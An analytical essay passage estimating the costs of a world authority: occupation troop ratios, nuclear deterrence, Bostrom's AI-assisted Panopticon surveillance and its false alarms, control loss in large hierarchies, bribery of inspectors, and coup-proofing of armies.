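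An authority that can defeat every army may still fail to govern a place. In his 1995 paper *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, compared past operations and found that the British had needed about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in both Malaya and Northern Ireland. Ordinary policing takes 2 or 3 officers per 1,000 in most countries. Military planners have since used 20 per 1,000 as a rough minimum for defeating an insurgency.

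The number of troops needed grows with the number of people they have to control, whatever weapons those people have. If a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in places that resisted, the authority would need about 16 million troops there. Lopez-Claros and colleagues say that their proposed limit of 1.2 million is slightly more than 6 percent of the world's active military personnel in 2018, which implies a total of just under 20 million. The authority would therefore need around four-fifths as many active personnel as all the world's states had in 2018.

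None of the planned forces is nearly large enough. At Quinlivan's ratio, Bloomfield's force of 500,000 could hold 25 million people, and the 2020 plan's 1.2 million could hold 60 million, about the population of Italy. Calling up all 2.4 million reservists as well would raise this to 180 million, or 2 percent of humanity. If the authority used outsiders and gave them two years at home for each year on duty, it would have to employ three people for each one in the field.

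Where people accept the force, it can be much smaller. Late in 1934 the League of Nations sent about 3,300 soldiers to the Saar, a territory on the French-German border, to supervise a vote on its future. That was about 4 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Local Nazi leaders called for a boycott, but the troops were popular, according to the history that Lopez-Claros and colleagues cite, and never had to use their weapons. But they were there for a single vote with an agreed purpose, and a permanent ruler could not count on the same welcome.

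Quinlivan's ratio comes from a handful of cases. Jeffrey Friedman tested it on 171 campaigns since the First World War in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). Governments with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better, but he found no evidence of a threshold at 20 per 1,000 or any other number. Governments also send more troops to places where they are losing, which makes extra troops look less useful than they are. The estimate of 16 million is therefore mainly a guide to the order of magnitude. An authority might hold some regions with far fewer soldiers than the ratio implies, and might lose others even if it sent more.

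Heavy spending does not guarantee control either. By 2017 the United States had spent about $4.3 trillion on its wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Syria, according to Brown University figures quoted by Lopez-Claros and colleagues. In 2020 they warned that without further spending the Taliban might return to power in Afghanistan, which happened the next year.

The cost of holding a tenth of humanity depends on how heavily the authority equips its soldiers. A divided world also pays for ordinary police, so about 3 of every 20 personnel can be left out of the comparison, leaving 14 million. At the $187,500 each that Lopez-Claros and colleagues assume, they would cost $2.6 trillion a year, or 2.3 percent of world output. But occupation troops need fewer ships and aircraft than an army built to fight other armies. If the authority paid only the third of that amount that covers pay and benefits,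 the cost would be about $0.9 trillion, or 0.8 percent.

Abolishing rivalry between states would save perhaps 1.5 to 1.8 percent of world output on arms. Resistance by a tenth of the population could use up anywhere from about half of that saving to more than all of it, even before counting the cost of inspectors and the damage done by the fighting. If only 1 percent resisted, the cost would be between 0.08 and 0.23 percent of world output, and most of the saving would remain. The size of the force therefore depends more on how many people are expected to resist than on any of the details of breakout, and nobody has a good way to estimate that number.

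### Should the authority keep nuclear weapons?

The breakout calculation assumes that a region needs a large army to defy the authority, but a few nuclear weapons might be enough. Ten warheads aimed at ten cities could stop an invasion even if the authority had thirty. Since outnumbering the region would help little, the authority has to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons or be able to deter their use.

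Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the authority two options. It could have every nuclear weapon dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilds one, or it could keep an arsenal "as a buffer against any breakout attempt". Bostrom does not say how large the arsenal should be or which option he prefers.

The main argument for letting the authority keep some nuclear weapons is that inspectors may miss some elsewhere. The world has about 12,000 warheads, so even if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, a region could still be hiding 120. An authority without nuclear weapons could not safely invade that region. With its own arsenal, it could at least threaten to retaliate if the region used its warheads. Keeping a hundred missiles would also cost much less than keeping several hundred thousand soldiers.

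Inspection is more likely to work for nuclear weapons than for most others, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some of the people making bombs would not care about retaliation, so no arsenal would help, and the authority would have to rely on surveillance.

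Schelling saw that any international force might have trouble making its threats believable, and a buffer has the same problem. A region that has secretly built tanks might doubt that the authority would destroy one of its cities in response, since the people killed would be the authority's own subjects. The threat is more believable against a region that has already used a nuclear weapon, so a buffer is better at deterring nuclear attack than at preventing rearmament.

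An arsenal is also worth seizing. A region that captures 5 percent of the authority's missiles may have enough to keep the authority out, whereas with 5 percent of its tanks the region would still have to win a war. Bloomfield wanted some of the missiles kept under the sea, out of any region's reach, but the authority would still have to trust their crews.

Clark and Sohn proposed a compromise in which a separate UN nuclear authority would hold the weapons and could release them to the Peace Force only if the General Assembly declared that someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. This would make it harder for the force to misuse the weapons, but it would add another decision when speed matters most. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would allow the force no weapons of mass destruction, though they want it to be able to destroy those held by others and prevent their manufacture.

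Nuclear weapons are of little use against a population that refuses to be governed. Lopez-Claros and colleagues point to nuclear powers that failed against much weaker opponents, including Britain at Suez in 1956, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A nuclear buffer might let the authority keep fewer conventional arms and save a few tenths of a percent of world output a year, but it would not replace any of the 14 million troops.

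## What would it cost to watch everyone?

A region that wants to defy a world authority has to build factories and train crews, which gives inspectors months to notice. Somebody who could destroy a city alone wouldn't need factories or crews, so the authority might have only hours to spot the preparations, and its soldiers and missiles would be no help. How closely it has to watch people therefore depends on how much harm a few of them can do and what they need to do it.

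### When a few people can destroy a city

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal loss. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,200 people today. They currently lack the means, but if a city-destroying weapon became easy to make, a few hundred of them could ruin civilisation without ever meeting. Punishment does not deter such people, so the authority would have to catch them before they acted.

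Winning people over would not solve this. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring civilisation down with a future weapon. Halving the pool of attackers helps only if the number required lies between half the pool and the whole pool. If that number could be anything from one to a million, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the chance of this is about 5 percent, because there are about 20 doublings between one and a million.

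Technology that makes attack easier can push rival states to spend more on arms, which increases what a single world authority would save. If individuals can use the technology too, the authority also has to spend more on watching its own people.

Independent states would also have to watch their people. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to monitor its citizens. A singleton could compel every region to monitor its people. A divided world might spend nearly as much and still lose cities to attackers based in the states that refused. He also suspects that better tools for controlling citizens could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

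### Watching an ingredient

If a weapon needs something rare, the authority can watch for it and leave most people alone. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) retells a remark by Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, that almost everything needed for a crude bomb was easy to buy except the plutonium. By controlling plutonium, the world can keep such bombs out of private hands.

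Watching everyone would cost very little. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on these safeguards, or about 2 cents for each person on Earth. A world authority would also need to guard military stocks and look for hidden plants. Even if it spent a hundred times as much, the cost would be less than 0.02 percent of world output.

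Biology is harder to monitor. Bostrom suggests background checks on staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. He points out that someone with bad intentions can now look for a country with lax rules, and that present rules mostly protect samples of dangerous microbes even though knowledge and technology are increasingly the greater concern. A singleton could fix the first problem by applying the same rules everywhere, but it would have as much trouble as anyone with the second.

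Controlling inputs fails when the inputs are everywhere, as with Bostrom's imagined bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. The authority would then have to watch what people do with ordinary objects.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers that classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough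 sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check that the officers do not abuse their position.

Bostrom wrote that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output, but he did not claim that it would cost $140. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year, or 1.0 percent of world output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, world output is about $205 trillion, so the share is 0.6 percent. Market rates are the better guide for cameras and computer chips, which cost about the same everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local staff.

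He added that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The world spends about 1.5 percent of its output on these. A system that cost 1.0 percent of output would have to cut that spending by two-thirds to pay for itself from these savings alone. Victims would gain too, and companies could spend less on guards, so a net saving is possible at that price. But an independent state could buy the same system and get the same savings, so they don't count in a singleton's favour.

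### What it costs a machine to watch

AI companies charge for access to their models by the token, a small unit of text, sound or image. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used token prices in March 2026 to estimate the cost of watching the United States. Ray Data Co's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026) sets out his arithmetic. He assumed 100 million cameras, each sending one picture every 10 seconds, at 1,000 tokens per picture and $0.10 per million tokens. This comes to about $30 billion a year, or $315 per camera.

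The price he used is the lowest that Google charges for any current model, according to *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a guide by the software company Morph. At that price, a camera on every person in the world would cost $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice Bostrom's figure. The system would have no sound and would miss anything that happened between pictures.

In August 2026, Google charged $0.002 a minute for live video and $0.005 a minute for live audio. At those prices, watching and listening to one person continuously for a year (525,600 minutes) would cost about $3,700. Covering the whole world would cost $30 trillion a year, or 26 percent of world output.

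Cheaper models can analyse recordings. Google's prices imply that a minute of live video and sound uses about 3,500 tokens. If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used the same number, analysing a year of continuous recording of one person would cost about $550 at the standard price of $0.30 per million tokens, or half that if the customer can wait for the results.

| Method | Dollars per person per year | Share of world output |
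|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's hypothetical price, everything included | 140 | 1.0% |
| Cheap model, delayed results | 276 | 2.0% |
| One picture every 10 seconds, no sound | 315 | 2.2% |
| Cheap model, standard price | 552 | 3.9% |
| Live model | 3,679 | 26% |

Except in the top row, these prices cover only the model's input. They leave out tags, data transmission, storage and staff. They are retail prices, so an authority that ran its own computers might pay much less. But nobody has ever tried to buy nearly this much analysis, and the extra demand for chips could push prices up.

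The authority can look through yesterday's recordings if an attack takes weeks to prepare, but it needs live analysis if an attack takes only an hour. For slow threats, such as a region secretly building an army, it could store the recordings and search them when it had a reason. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) describes systems that now let people ask questions about footage in ordinary language and get answers.

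Patel expects the cost of a given AI capability to drop tenfold each year, which would bring live watching from $3,700 to $140 in under 18 months. But between May 2025 and August 2026, Google's price for live video fell only by about half, from $2.10 to $1.00 per million tokens, and its price for live audio rose from $2.10 to $3.00. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model may be better at the job. If the cost only halved each year, live watching would take almost five years to reach $140.

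The authority could also cut the cost to about $185 per person by having a simple program on the tag filter out sleep, meals and desk work and send only 5 percent of the day to the live model. But a plotter would then only have to fool the simple program.

The tags are less of a problem. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, as saying that its redesigned body camera costs $70. A tag that cost the same and lasted two years would take up $35 of the $140. Smaller customers pay much more for surveillance. Early customers of Flock Safety, which sells cameras that record passing cars, paid $2,000 to $3,000 a year for a camera subscription, according to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, published by a16z, one of Flock's investors.

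China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). At Flock's early prices they would cost at least $1.2 trillion a year, about 6 percent of China's output, so China must be paying far less. If the world had as many cameras per person, there would be about 3.5 billion, and analyzing one picture from each every 10 seconds would cost $1.1 trillion a year at Patel's price. That happens to be almost the same as Bostrom's total, but fixed cameras would miss most of what people do at home.

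### False alarms

Software that watches 8.2 billion people will sometimes mistake cooking for suspicious chemistry, so people have to review what it flags. If it flags each person once every 1,000 days on average, there are 8.2 million flags a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 500 million hours a year. A full-time worker does about 1,800 hours a year, so the authority needs about 280,000 reviewers. If each costs $30,000 a year, roughly what the average worker worldwide produces, the total is about $8 billion a year, less than 0.01 percent of world output.

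If the software flagged each person once a day, the authority would need a thousand times as many reviewers, about 280 million. That is 14 times as many people as serve in all the world's armed forces, and they would cost 7 percent of world output. Even one flag per person per week would require 40 million reviewers, who would cost about $1.2 trillion and use up Bostrom's whole budget, leaving nothing for cameras.

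Software that judges each wearer every 10 seconds makes 8,640 judgements per wearer a day. To flag each wearer only once every 1,000 days, it can raise no more than one false alarm in about 8.6 million judgements. 404 Media reports that AI weapon detectors in schools have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. Software watching the whole world would have to handle far more varied situations than those in a school.

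The real plots would also be hard to see among the false alarms. Suppose each of 8,200 would-be destroyers sets off one flag a year. At the low rate there would be 3 billion flags a year, so only one in 365,000 would be real. The average reviewer would come across a real plot once every 34 years, and most would probably stop paying attention.

Reviewers often do not keep up even with far fewer reports. McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, notes that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. Immigration agents search the database of reports about a million times a year. These searches help with people the agents already suspect, but they would not stop a bomber nobody suspected.

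Bostrom mentions another way to staff the system. The software would send each flagged recording, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and if at least 10 of them thought it deserved a closer look, it would go to the authorities. Reviewing the recordings would take each person an average of one minute a day if there were one flag per person every 1,000 days, but nearly 17 hours a day if there were one flag per person every day.

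It may be better to watch fewer people. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. If the list included one person in a thousand, even live analysis at Google's price would cost only $30 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of world output. But somebody would have to choose the names, and a careful plotter would avoid doing anything that got them on the list.

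### Visits, arrests and innocent prisoners

Suppose reviewers find 1 percent of flags worrying enough to send two officers, and each visit takes three hours including travel. These figures are invented, since nobody has run such a system. If each person is flagged once every 1,000 days on average, officers make 30 million visits a year, and the authority needs about 100,000 of them. If each person is flagged once a day, there are 30 billion visits a year, almost four for every person on Earth, and the authority needs 100 million officers.

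If 1 percent of the 30 million visits end in an arrest, the police arrest 300,000 people a year. At most 8,200 of them are plotters, so there are about 36 innocent people for each guilty one. If each case took investigators, lawyers and judges 100 hours, the work would require about 17,000 full-time staff. Their wages would be a tiny part of the total.

Courts normally release people when the evidence is weak, but an authority that feared losing a city might not. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If the estimates were accurate and most prisoners were near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 would be innocent. He thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

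With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners, in addition to the roughly 11 million people in the world's prisons today. If each prisoner costs $30,000 a year to hold and would otherwise produce $30,000, the yearly loss is about $50 billion, or 0.04 percent of world output. That is much less than the cost of reviewing flags once a week, but it counts only the cost of holding prisoners and their lost work. Most people would pay far more than $60,000 to avoid a year in prison for something they hadn't done, so the true loss is much larger.

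### What critics object to and what Bostrom concedes

Nielsen takes the danger of easily made weapons seriously but doubts that Bostrom's solution is worth it. He calls it extreme and suspects that there are others. Some of these could be much cheaper than watching everyone. Good vaccines and protective masks would reduce the harm from an engineered disease even if nobody knew who made it. If these defences were good enough, the disease would no longer devastate civilisation by default, and the argument for the Panopticon would not apply to it.

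He also asks whether surveillance could protect freedom. Apple, he says, knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about the average citizen, yet companies like it seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He thinks surveillance systems could be designed much better, since most have had little outside oversight and have rarely split the work among organisations with different motives. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it protects people's liberties while stopping catastrophes, but he has not worked out how to build one. The comparison with Apple is weaker for a singleton, because people who distrust Apple can switch to another company but could not switch to another world authority.

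Schneier on Security warns more about the enforcement of ordinary rules than about bombs. A system that can recognise bomb-making can also recognise jaywalking, and the software could fine people on the spot. The post predicts profound chilling effects on personal freedom, democracy and social progress. Some of this would reduce economic output. If people who know they are always watched try fewer odd ideas, and growth slows by just 0.1 percentage points a year, the world will be about 3 percent poorer after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. That yearly loss would be three times the yearly cost of the Panopticon at $140 per person. Nobody has measured whether the effect would be that large, and Bostrom thinks that less crime and more trust might encourage useful activities instead.

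Bostrom accepts that his proposed system for watching everyone could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people bland and cautious. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try an alternative. He discusses these dangers only briefly because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

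As a compromise, Bostrom considers building the system in advance but not using it fully until a threat appears. This would save most of the money for analysis and reviewers, but with tags at $70 that last two years, the hardware alone would cost about $290 billion a year, or 0.25 percent of world output. The reason to build early is that a threat might come with only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to make reliable. But Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it.

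To reduce that risk, he suggests a system that runs only when several independent groups all give permission, and that shows each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He says further study is needed to tell whether this would work in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic after an attack.

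## Who controls the enforcers, and what does that cost?

A world authority would depend on soldiers, inspectors and reviewers who have their own aims and information. Some would misunderstand their orders, some would take bribes, and the army's commanders might try to take over. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. As with ordinary policing, the comparison should include only the extra cost of having one world hierarchy instead of many national ones.

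### What gets lost on the way down

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson gave the standard account of how large organisations lose control. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A boss can supervise only so many people, so a bigger organisation needs more layers, and each layer loses some of what the one above intended.

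Some of this loss would occur even if everybody wanted the same thing, because messages change as people repeat them. Williamson cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

Suppose every superior has ten subordinates, and 95 percent of the original intention survives each layer of command. A chain covering 100 million people has eight layers below the top, so 66 percent of the intention (0.95⁸) reaches the bottom. A chain covering 10 billion people has ten layers, and 60 percent reaches the bottom. The two extra layers lose about 10 percent of what remained after eight.

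The example puts the whole population in one chain of command, which no government has ever achieved. If only one person in 100 worked for the authority, the chains would have six and eight layers, but the difference would still be two. The example also assumes that the loss is the same at every layer, that the top never checks the bottom directly, and that ten subordinates per manager is normal. Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* reports that managers in most organisations have between 4 and 10, so ten is at the favourable end of that range.

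| Intention surviving each layer | Subordinates per superior | Reaching the bottom, 100 million people | Reaching the bottom, 10 billion people | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 92% | 90% | 2% |
| 95% | 10 | 66% | 60% | 10% |
| 95% | 4 | 51% | 43% | 16% |
| 90% | 10 | 43% | 35% | 19% |

Using a country of 100 million as the comparison also favors the divided world, because India and China each have about 1.4 billion people. Going from 1.4 billion to 8.2 billion adds less than one layer of ten. If each layer retains 95 percent, the further loss is about 4 percent.

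If enforcers are 10 percent less effective, the authority needs about 11 percent more of them. In the invented example at the start, force and monitoring cost 1.8 percent of world output, so the extra staff would cost a modest 0.2 percent. But an authority that tried to run the world's farms and factories through the same chain would lose 10 percent of their output, several times what it could save on arms. Control loss is therefore a much stronger argument against a world planned economy than against an authority that only polices weapons.

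Extra layers also slow the response. If each one holds a report of a secret arms factory for a week, two of them add two weeks. Each month of delay costs $29 billion a year in the breakout example, so two weeks would cost about $13 billion a year.

### Is there a size at which control fails?

Williamson used control loss, the weakening of a superior's intentions as they pass down a hierarchy, to explain why firms don't grow forever. In an invented example, a firm's workers would each produce twice their wage if they followed the owner's intentions perfectly. Each superior has ten subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them, so managers' pay raises the wage bill to about 1.18 times the workers' wages. If 95 percent of the owner's intentions survive each layer, a worker *x* layers below the top produces 2 × 0.95^x times the wage. That is 1.20 at ten layers, which covers the wage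 bill, but 1.14 at eleven, which doesn't. The firm could therefore employ 10 billion workers before it lost money. At 90 percent, it could have only five layers below the top, or 100,000 workers.

The limit is thus extremely sensitive to a number that Williamson assumed. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive that number from people's reasons for working or shirking, and the limit disappeared.

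In their model, a supervisor checks workers at random and docks the pay of anyone who has been idle. Since workers don't know when the check will come, one supervisor can keep several of them busy. Somebody else checks the supervisors in the same way, and so on up to the owner. Each layer has the same reason to work as the layer below it, so if a firm with one layer makes enough profit, the owner can keep adding layers and the profit keeps growing. With ten people under each supervisor, the firm needs about 11 supervisors for every 100 workers, whether it has a million workers or 10 billion. The owner's limited time restricts the firm's size only if workers know when the boss is watching, because they then work only while she watches.

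Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches. He assumed that a manager's effort affects output directly, as well as through the people the manager supervises. If nobody can be induced to work at full effort, each layer multiplies output by a fraction below one, and output per worker falls towards zero as layers are added. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, objected that Qian does not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter in this way. (Readers also disagree about what Qian found. Goubko and Mishin think his firms can grow without limit, while Mookherjee reports a limit in one of his two cases.)

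For an army or a police force, Qian's assumption seems more realistic. A district commander checks that patrols go out, but she also decides where to send them, and if she decides badly, their hard work is wasted. She may not need to pass on detailed orders from the top, though. The authority could give her a short list of rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leave the rest to her.

Hugh van der Mandele and Arjen van Witteloostuijn (2015) argue in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment with honest staff. They describe a vicious circle in which a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers, and then asks worse questions. They simulated a boss and a subordinate over 100 rounds of decisions. Control collapsed suddenly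 in eight of ten runs, and in the other two it collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer.

The first version of the model produced no collapse. Its designers thought this was unrealistic and changed the model so that poor requests would distort the answers more than proportionally. The collapse comes from that change, which rests on laboratory studies of memory, and they acknowledge that the model proves nothing. The model also leaves out the obvious remedy for a boss who suspects her reports are wrong, which is to visit the site or send somebody else.

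Experience with very large chains of command is limited. Canbäck wrote in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 thesis, that no American company then had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart has since passed two million employees. No single commander has ever controlled all the world's armed forces. Some rulers, such as the emperors of Qing China, have kept the chain short by employing very few officials.

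### Watching the people who watch

Supervisors also need supervision. Adding more of them doesn't solve this problem if each new one is just as likely to shirk or take bribes.

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would cost them more than a bribe was worth. Suppose an official earns *x* a year above the market wage and the interest rate is *r*. Dismissal costs the official x/r. If the chance of being caught is *p*, a bribe *B* is not worth taking as long as

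p × x/r ≥ B, which means x ≥ rB/p

With an interest rate of 3 percent and a 50 percent chance of being caught, an inspector needs an extra $60,000 a year to resist a $1 million bribe. For a million inspectors, that is $60 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of world output. Most of this is a transfer, so only the output lost through the extra taxes counts toward the singleton's cost. Becker and Stigler suggested that officials could pay a fee when they take the job, which would return the extra pay to the public in advance. They also suggested that officials forfeit their pensions if dismissed, so that those near retirement would still have something to lose.

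Paying inspectors extra works against ordinary corruption but could fail against a breakout. A region that secretly spends $575 billion a year on weapons, as in the earlier example, could easily offer an inspector a $1 billion bribe, and it would take $60 million a year in extra pay to outweigh that.

Another way to prevent bribery is to reward inspectors for finding violations. The economist Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that an employer can stop a supervisor from colluding with a worker by paying a bonus for evidence that the worker would want to hide. The authority would pay such a bonus only when an inspector found a hidden factory, so even a very large bonus would cost little on average. But in Tirole's model, as Mookherjee describes it, the supervisor can suppress evidence and cannot invent it. An inspector who could earn $1 billion by finding a weapon would have a strong reason to plant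 one.

Keeping the bonus secret could make bribery harder. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) find that an employer can sometimes gain by randomly varying a monitor's incentives, because a criminal then doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. Threats against inspectors would need a different remedy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study cases in which the person under investigation can retaliate against whoever reports him, and a regional government could retaliate against an inspector's family more easily than most criminals can.

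In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) proposes a way to end the regress. The employer sometimes asks the monitor a question whose answer the employer already knows, which makes the monitor responsible for getting the answer right. An earlier draft, Rahman (2010), explains the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would lead Bob to invent mismatches, while a fixed wage would let him skip the count. So Ann sometimes secretly removes money. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the till to know what to tell her.

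In his formal example, effort costs a worker and a monitor $1 each. The employer secretly tells the worker to be idle on, say, 1 day in 100. The monitor gets $100 for correctly reporting an idle day and $1.01 for correctly reporting a working day. If he looks, he earns about $2 a day on average and spends $1 of effort. If he always reports "working" without looking, he earns about $1 a day on average and spends nothing. His net gain is the same either way, so slightly higher payments make it worthwhile to look. Nobody has to watch the monitor, because the employer can check his reports against the secret instructions.

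Governments already use tests like this. American airport security staff see fake bombs on their X-ray screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets near officers to check whether they hand in the money. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the patrols.

A world surveillance system could use the same method to keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example with few false alarms, the average reviewer would see a real plot once every 34 years. If 1 percent of the recordings were staged plots, each reviewer would see about 100 of them a year. The tests would require 2,800 extra reviewers, who would cost about $80 million a year.

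Rahman acknowledges that workers can defeat the method by telling the monitor which days are tests, and that it requires very large rewards if tests are rare. A world authority would also have to trust whoever plans the tests, since that person could sell the list. And the method only disciplines people below the one who sets the tests, so if the head of the authority is corrupt, nobody above him can test him.

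### An army strong enough to take over

A commander who could seize control of the world has far more to gain than an inspector who takes a bribe. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites earlier research showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

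McMahon and Slantchev argue that an outside enemy makes a coup less attractive, because a general who takes over also has to deal with that enemy. This contradicts the usual view that a ruler faces the greatest danger of a coup when an enemy forces her to build a strong army.

In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *m*. The ruler's own guard has strength 1. If the general attempts a coup, he beats the guard with probability m/(m + 1), and the attempt costs him *c*. Then a threat of strength *T* arrives, and an army of strength *m* defeats it with probability m/(m + T). Ruling is worth 1, and serving loyally is worth *b*, which is less than 1. A general who loses to the guard or to the threat gets nothing. (The model also allows generals to differ in competence, which this simplified version leaves out.)

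- loyalty is worth b × m/(m + T)
- a coup is worth m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c

The general therefore stays loyal if

(m/(m + 1) − b) × m/(m + T) ≤ c

A greater threat makes the left side smaller, because there is less chance that anyone will survive to enjoy power.

Suppose b is 0.4 and c is 0.2, and the ruler builds an army of strength 4. If there is no threat, the left side is 0.4 and the general attempts a coup. If the threat also has strength 4, the left side is 0.2 and the general stays loyal. With no threat, the largest army the ruler can trust has strength 1.5.

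An authority with no rivals would usually be like the ruler who faces no threat. It could save money by keeping a small army, but if a region rebelled with a strength of 4, an army of 1.5 would defeat it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an army of 4. The authority could instead keep the larger army and buy its loyalty by raising the value of serving from 0.4 to 0.6 of the value of ruling.

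In McMahon and Slantchev's account, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a mix of rewards and limits that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes it less able to fight. Problems arise when the general knows more about the threat than she does. If she expects a threat of 4 and builds an army of 4, but the general knows there is no threat, he takes over. If she expects no threat and he knows a large one is coming, he stays loyal, but his army is too weak to meet it.

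This problem could be especially bad for a world authority. States can learn about an enemy's army from spies, newspapers and allies. A world authority would learn about secret arms factories mainly from its own inspectors and soldiers, who could exaggerate the danger to get a bigger budget or conceal it until they were ready to act. The authority could reduce the risk by keeping the inspectors separate from the army and letting outside journalists and scientists check their findings.

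McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises, which fits the claim that danger makes armies more loyal. But an army can also betray a ruler by declining to stop a rebellion, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so their officers may not care much whether the ruler falls. In his model, only a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top makes a competent army reliably loyal.

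A moderate independence movement could therefore be more dangerous to a world authority than a fanatical one. If a rebellious region promised to keep the local garrison's officers in their posts with the same pay, the officers would have little reason to fight. The authority could rotate officers and post them far from their home regions, but they would then know less about the places they had to control.

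### What it costs to make a coup difficult

Rulers protect themselves from their own armies in many ways, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan, whose ratio of soldiers to inhabitants appeared earlier, described several of these methods in a 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. The rulers gave important posts to relatives and members of trusted groups. Saddam Hussein, for instance, recruited heavily from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. The rulers also built a second army to balance the regular one and set up several security agencies that watched each other.

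McMahon and Slantchev's model gives an idea of what a second army costs. Suppose again that there is no outside threat and the regular army has a strength of 4. The general stays loyal if his chance of beating the guard is no more than 60 percent, so the ruler has to raise the guard's strength from 1 to about 2.7. She then pays for 6.7 units of force instead of 5, a third more. The guard's commander is also deterred, because his chance of beating the army is only 40 percent, but the ruler has no other force to stop the two commanders if they act together.

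In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke an attempt, because regular officers see it as a threat to their position.

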